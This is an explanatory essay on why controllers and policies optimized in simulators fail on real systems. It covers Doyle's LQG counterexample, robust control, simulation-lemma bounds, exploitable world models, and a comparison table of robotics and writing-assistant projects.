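Control engineers have known since 1978 that a solution can fail on a target that differs from the simulator by 1%, even if the simulator has the right equations and the search finds the true optimum.

By 1978, control engineers could compute exactly the best controller for a system with linear equations, bell-curve noise and a quadratic cost. This controller, the *LQG regulator*, has two parts. An estimator runs a copy of the model alongside the system and corrects it with each sensor reading, and a feedback rule turns the estimated state into a motor command. Engineers had recently proved that the feedback rule alone, with perfect sensors, tolerates large errors in the model, such as a motor with little more than half the expected strength. *Guaranteed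 margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed when the controller includes the estimator.

Doyle proved this with one small example:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

sensor reading = x₁ + v

Here u is the motor command, w is a random disturbance and v is sensor noise. Without control, both x₁ and x₂ grow without limit. The number m is the *loop gain*, which is how strongly the motor really responds, and the model assumes that it is 1. The designer chooses two weights. One, q, sets how much deviations cost compared with motor effort. The other, σ, is the assumed strength of the disturbance compared with the sensor noise. Define

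f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df). If both weights are 60, f and d are both 10, and the limit is 1.01. A motor 1% stronger than the model assumes stops the system from settling, and a slightly stronger one makes it diverge. A motor about 7% too weak also destabilises it.

Raising the weights to tighten control makes this worse. With both at 10,000, the controller tolerates a motor only about 0.01% too strong. Lower weights help a little, but f and d are always above 4, so the tolerance never reaches 6.25%. The same feedback rule with exact readings of both x₁ and x₂ works for any loop gain above 0.2. The fragility comes from the estimator, whose model is slightly wrong about the motor.

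The example is somewhat contrived, because the same disturbance affects both quantities at once. If it enters only through the motor, a designer can recover most of the lost tolerance by assuming a very large disturbance when designing the estimator. Doyle's result shows that optimality does not guarantee any tolerance, so engineers have to check each design. It does not show that optimal controllers usually fail.

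Learned controllers can have the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple learning method to a version of Doyle's example. The optimal controller tolerated a motor up to 2% too weak or 0.07% too strong. The learned controller scored 8.3% worse than the optimum and was only slightly more robust, tolerating a motor up to 3.7% too weak or 1.1% too strong. The researchers computed every expected reward exactly, so luck in the simulated runs did not cause the fragility.

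In this example, stronger random disturbances during training reduce the tolerance further. By contrast, randomly scaling the motor command up or down by as much as 40% during training produced controllers that tolerated much larger errors but performed less well on the original model. Noise that comes from outside a system doesn't prepare a controller for an error in how the system itself responds, which is probably also why random shoves did not help Minitaur.

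*Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems* (2025) warns that even without a simulator, controllers optimized directly on experimental data can react badly to arbitrarily small perturbations.

### Planning for the worst case

*Robust control*, which engineers developed partly in response to Doyle's example, starts from the assumption that the model is wrong. Slides from a University of Minnesota lecture describe the usual recipe. The engineer writes down a nominal model and a limit on how far the real system may differ from it, then analyses every system within that limit. In terms of scores, a robust designer chooses the policy with the best worst case:

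maximize over π: min over M in U of J_M(π)

where U is the set of models within the limit and J_M(π) is the policy's score in model M.

This caution can make the walking robot slower than it needs to be. Suppose the engineer knows that long strides slip but not by how much, so the true speed at stride length x is 2x − cx², with c somewhere between 0 and 1. Training in a simulator that leaves out slipping leads to the longest stride the robot can manage, say 3. Domain randomization, with c drawn evenly from the range, leads to the stride with the best average speed, which is 2. Robust control leads to a stride of 1.

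| Method | Stride | True speed if c = 0.25 | True speed if c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator without slipping | 3 | 3.75 | −3 |
| Best average | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Best worst case | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

The robust stride is the only one that works on the slippery floor, but on the better floor it gives less than half the speed of the longest stride. The guarantee also covers only the errors the engineer included. If c were really 2.5, even a stride of 1 would send the robot backwards.

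Ben Recht's *Reticulating Splines* (2026) connects this history to modern robot training. Recht argues that reinforcement learning for robots is still optimal control, since it minimizes a designed cost function subject to a system's dynamics. The main change is that people no longer write down the equations of motion, because they assume the simulator will compute them. The old warnings from robust control therefore still apply. One is that training fits quirks of the simulator that the real world lacks, which Recht calls a major danger even in linear systems. He says many people ignore these warnings because robust control gives them conservative policies.

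A Stanford CS224R lecture (2026) calls domain randomization "essentially, robust control". Recht instead compares it to *dual control*, a 1960s line of work that seeks controllers with good average performance over a range of possible systems. The table supports Recht's comparison, because optimizing for the average leads to a different stride than optimizing for the worst case, as robust control does. Domain randomization comes closer to robust control if the trainer concentrates on the hardest versions of the simulator, as some methods do.

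Recht adds that real recordings may not be enough to correct a simulator. An expensive robot always runs with its built-in controllers on, which can hide how the robot itself works. Suppose a machine's next state is a·x + b·u, and its controller always sets u = −0.6x. A machine with a = 1.1 and b = 1 then moves from x to 0.5x at every step. So does a machine with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, so nobody can tell the two apart from recordings made with this controller. With the controller off, the first machine's state keeps growing, while the second's shrinks toward zero. The same problem arises with a log from a house whose thermostat always reacts in the same way, because nobody can work out from it how fast the house cools and how strongly the boiler heats.

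Feedback can also hide errors that don't matter. *Coarse-ID Control* (2018), an earlier post on Recht's blog, describes a controller that performed well with a poor model built from only ten samples. In the 2026 post, Recht describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. This resembles the result for Spot, the four-legged robot that navigated better after training in a simulator without working legs. Recht concludes that a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", which are usually impossible to know in advance. In another post, Recht writes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes rather than from mathematical rigour.

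### How far a small error can spread

The *simulation lemma*, which dates back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, limits the performance gap of any policy. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the simulator computes rewards correctly. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state in one step. For example, if a real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and the simulated one never falls, δ is 0.01. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the lemma is

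|J_sim(π) − J_target(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the limit is 99. The highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula counts errors more than once. It allows another 1% of the probability to go wrong at every step, so that after 100 steps more than all of it has gone wrong. In fact at least (1 − δ)^t of the probability still agrees after t steps, which is 37% after 100. Their corrected limit is

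|J_sim(π) − J_target(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

and it gives 49.7 instead of 99.

No better general limit is possible, because a simple case reaches this one. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while it is upright, and the simulated robot never falls. The real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Its simulated score is 100 and its real score is 50.3. If the real robot instead has a one in five chance of getting up at each step, its score is about 95.5. The same 1% error therefore lowers the score by nearly 50 points when a fall is permanent, but by less than 5 when the robot can recover.

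A policy chosen in the simulator can score below the best policy for the target by up to twice the limit on the simulator's scoring error. The simulator may score the best policy 49.7 points too low and the chosen one 49.7 points too high, for a possible loss of 99.5 points out of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how people train the simulator, because sharper analysis cannot lower the limit.

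### When a simulator ranks policies in the wrong order

A simulator with a large performance gap can still rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from May 2026, therefore defines exploitation by the order of the policies. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_target(π) > J_target(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

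In the walking example, strides of 1 and 2 are such a pair. A stride of 1 does better on the floor, by 1 to 0, but a stride of 2 does better in the simulator, by 4 to 2.

The main result is that exploitable simulators are almost unavoidable. Suppose the available policies include some that can vary slightly in every direction, as the settings of a neural network can. Then the simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the right order, or either the simulator or the target gives every policy the same score.

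The proof compares the direction of change to a policy that raises the simulated score fastest with the direction that raises the real score fastest. If these differ at any policy, a small step in some direction raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, which produces a misranked pair. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. An inaccurate simulator can therefore be safe, for example if it computes a speed of 2x when the true speed is 1.5x, but only if its errors never change the order of the policies. The result also holds if the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies.

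Other researchers had already proved a similar result about reward hacking, comparing two rewards instead of two worlds. The 2026 paper shows that whenever a simulator error misranks two policies, some wrong reward would misrank them the same way in the true world. But a wrong reward can also cause misrankings that no simulator error could. For example, if the reward depends only on which button a program presses, a wrong reward can favour the wrong button, but the simulator's mistakes about what happens next can't change the ranking.

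Very small misrankings hardly matter in practice. The paper therefore also asks when a simulator can misrank two policies by more than ε points in both worlds at once. The answer depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead count. No such pair exists as long as the horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1 (one step's full reward), this *safe horizon* is 11 steps. Making the simulator ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33 steps. A safe horizon of 100 steps would require an error of about one in 10,000 per step. These figures give some theoretical support to the short rollouts of 1 to 15 steps that worked best for Janner's group, although the group did not use this formula to choose them.

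The theorem shows that misranked pairs exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. If the robot's legs are too short for strides above 1, every misranked pair is out of its reach. Training can also stop early or settle on another good policy. The paper lists among its limitations that small, rare misrankings are unlikely to matter for safety, and its proofs cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions. The simulator that trained ANYmal, the four-legged robot from Zurich, was almost certainly exploitable by this definition, yet ANYmal lost only about 5% of its speed on a real floor. Since the definition covers nearly every simulator outside board games, it can't explain why some projects succeeded and others failed.

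### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ in where the simulator was wrong, how hard the learner searched and how much data from the target the researchers used:

| Case | Main error in the simulator | Search | Data from the target | Result on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program | None | 44 million games | Not needed | Lost none of 100 games to a champion program |
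| SHRDLU | Left out most difficulties | None | None | Never grew beyond blocks |
| Khepera robot, measured noise | Small sensor errors | 1,000 networks per run | Sensor and motor readings | Behaved much as in simulation |
| Four-legged robot in Paris, plain evolution | Contact with the floor | Evolution of two numbers | None during evolution | Lost two thirds of its score |
| OpenAI's hand, turning a block | Soft fingertips and tendons | 100 years of practice | Measurements and months of trials | 13 turns in a row, against 50 in simulation |
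| ANYmal | Motors | Up to 11 hours at about 1,000 times real speed | Four minutes of motor recordings | Lost 5% of its speed |
| End-to-end house robot, first version | Camera images | 80,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | None | Failed all ten searches |
| *Doom*, low temperature | Monsters never fired | Evolution | 10,000 random games | No better than random movement |
| *Doom*, temperature of 1.15 | Erratic fireballs | Evolution | The same games, plus tests to choose the temperature | Solved the level |
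| Humanoid in a learned model | Box jumped into the hand | Reinforcement learning | About 21 hours of recordings, partly from seven rounds of repair | Lifted the box in eight of ten trials |
| Writing assistant, role-played users | Unrealistic users | Reinforcement learning | None | No better than before training |
| Writing assistant, fine-tuned users | Less unrealistic users | Reinforcement learning | Messages from real users | Won 58% of comparisons |

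The kind of failure matters mainly for choosing a repair, and it doesn't separate these cases well. In *Doom*, a higher temperature fixed both the vanishing fireballs and the monsters that never fired, although only the first involved exploitation. The humanoid's policy exploited its simulator as blatantly as Sims's swimmers did, yet the robot eventually succeeded. Artifactual problems and missing difficulties are harder to notice because no policy does anything absurd, which may partly explain why the blocks world lasted so long.

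How hard a system searched explains the outcomes less well, at least across projects. The chess program searched harder than almost any other system in the table but lost no performance on the real task, because its simulator had no errors. ANYmal trained far longer than the Paris robot and transferred much better. Nobody ran a search in SHRDLU's world, and the networks that estimated parameters from simulated experiments were badly wrong without searching for anything.

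The amount of search matters more within a single flawed simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) found that much more training in one version of a simulator did not help a policy under changed conditions and could make it worse. Yin's group saw real success decline during long practice in its world model while the simulated scores kept rising. This matches the walking example, where practice helps up to a stride of 1 and hurts afterwards. The turning point depends on the simulator, so the result can't be predicted from the amount of search alone. Spot's controllers did best with ten times as much practice, in a simulator whose simplifications happened to be harmless.

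Access to real data best separates the successes from the failures. Outside games, most of the successes used some measurement or recording of the target, and most of the clear failures used little or none. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within one project, where the robot and the researchers stayed the same. ANYmal could not take a step until its simulator included a model of its motors learned from recordings. In Paris, the difference between simulated and real scores fell from more than 100% to less than 10% once the algorithm could test a few gaits on the robot. The two writing assistants differed only in whether their simulated users had learned from real messages.

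Comparing one project with another is less reliable. A team that never tests its system on the real task has no success to report, so real data will look useful partly because teams need it to find out whether their systems work. Teams with access to real robots may also have more money and experience.

Training without real data sometimes works. Tobin's group trained a network only on computer-drawn pictures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Muratore's randomized policies, also trained without real data, balanced real machines. In both cases the researchers knew roughly what to vary, so they didn't need real recordings. Data from the wrong source can also do harm, as Gervet's group found with its simulator's built-in sensor noise.

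A small amount of real data was often enough if it showed where the simulator was wrong, as with ANYmal's motor recordings and the few real trials that Mouret and colleagues used. In the walking example, one real trial at a stride of 2 would reveal the problem, which a thousand trials at 0.1 would barely show.

OpenAI's hand doesn't fit this explanation well. Its team had careful measurements, extensive practice and months of real trials, yet the hand lost more of its performance than ANYmal, which had far less of all three. The simulation lemma may partly explain this, because the hand can't recover from dropping the block, just as the fallen robot can't get up. The hand's simulator may not have been much worse than ANYmal's, but its errors were harder to recover from.
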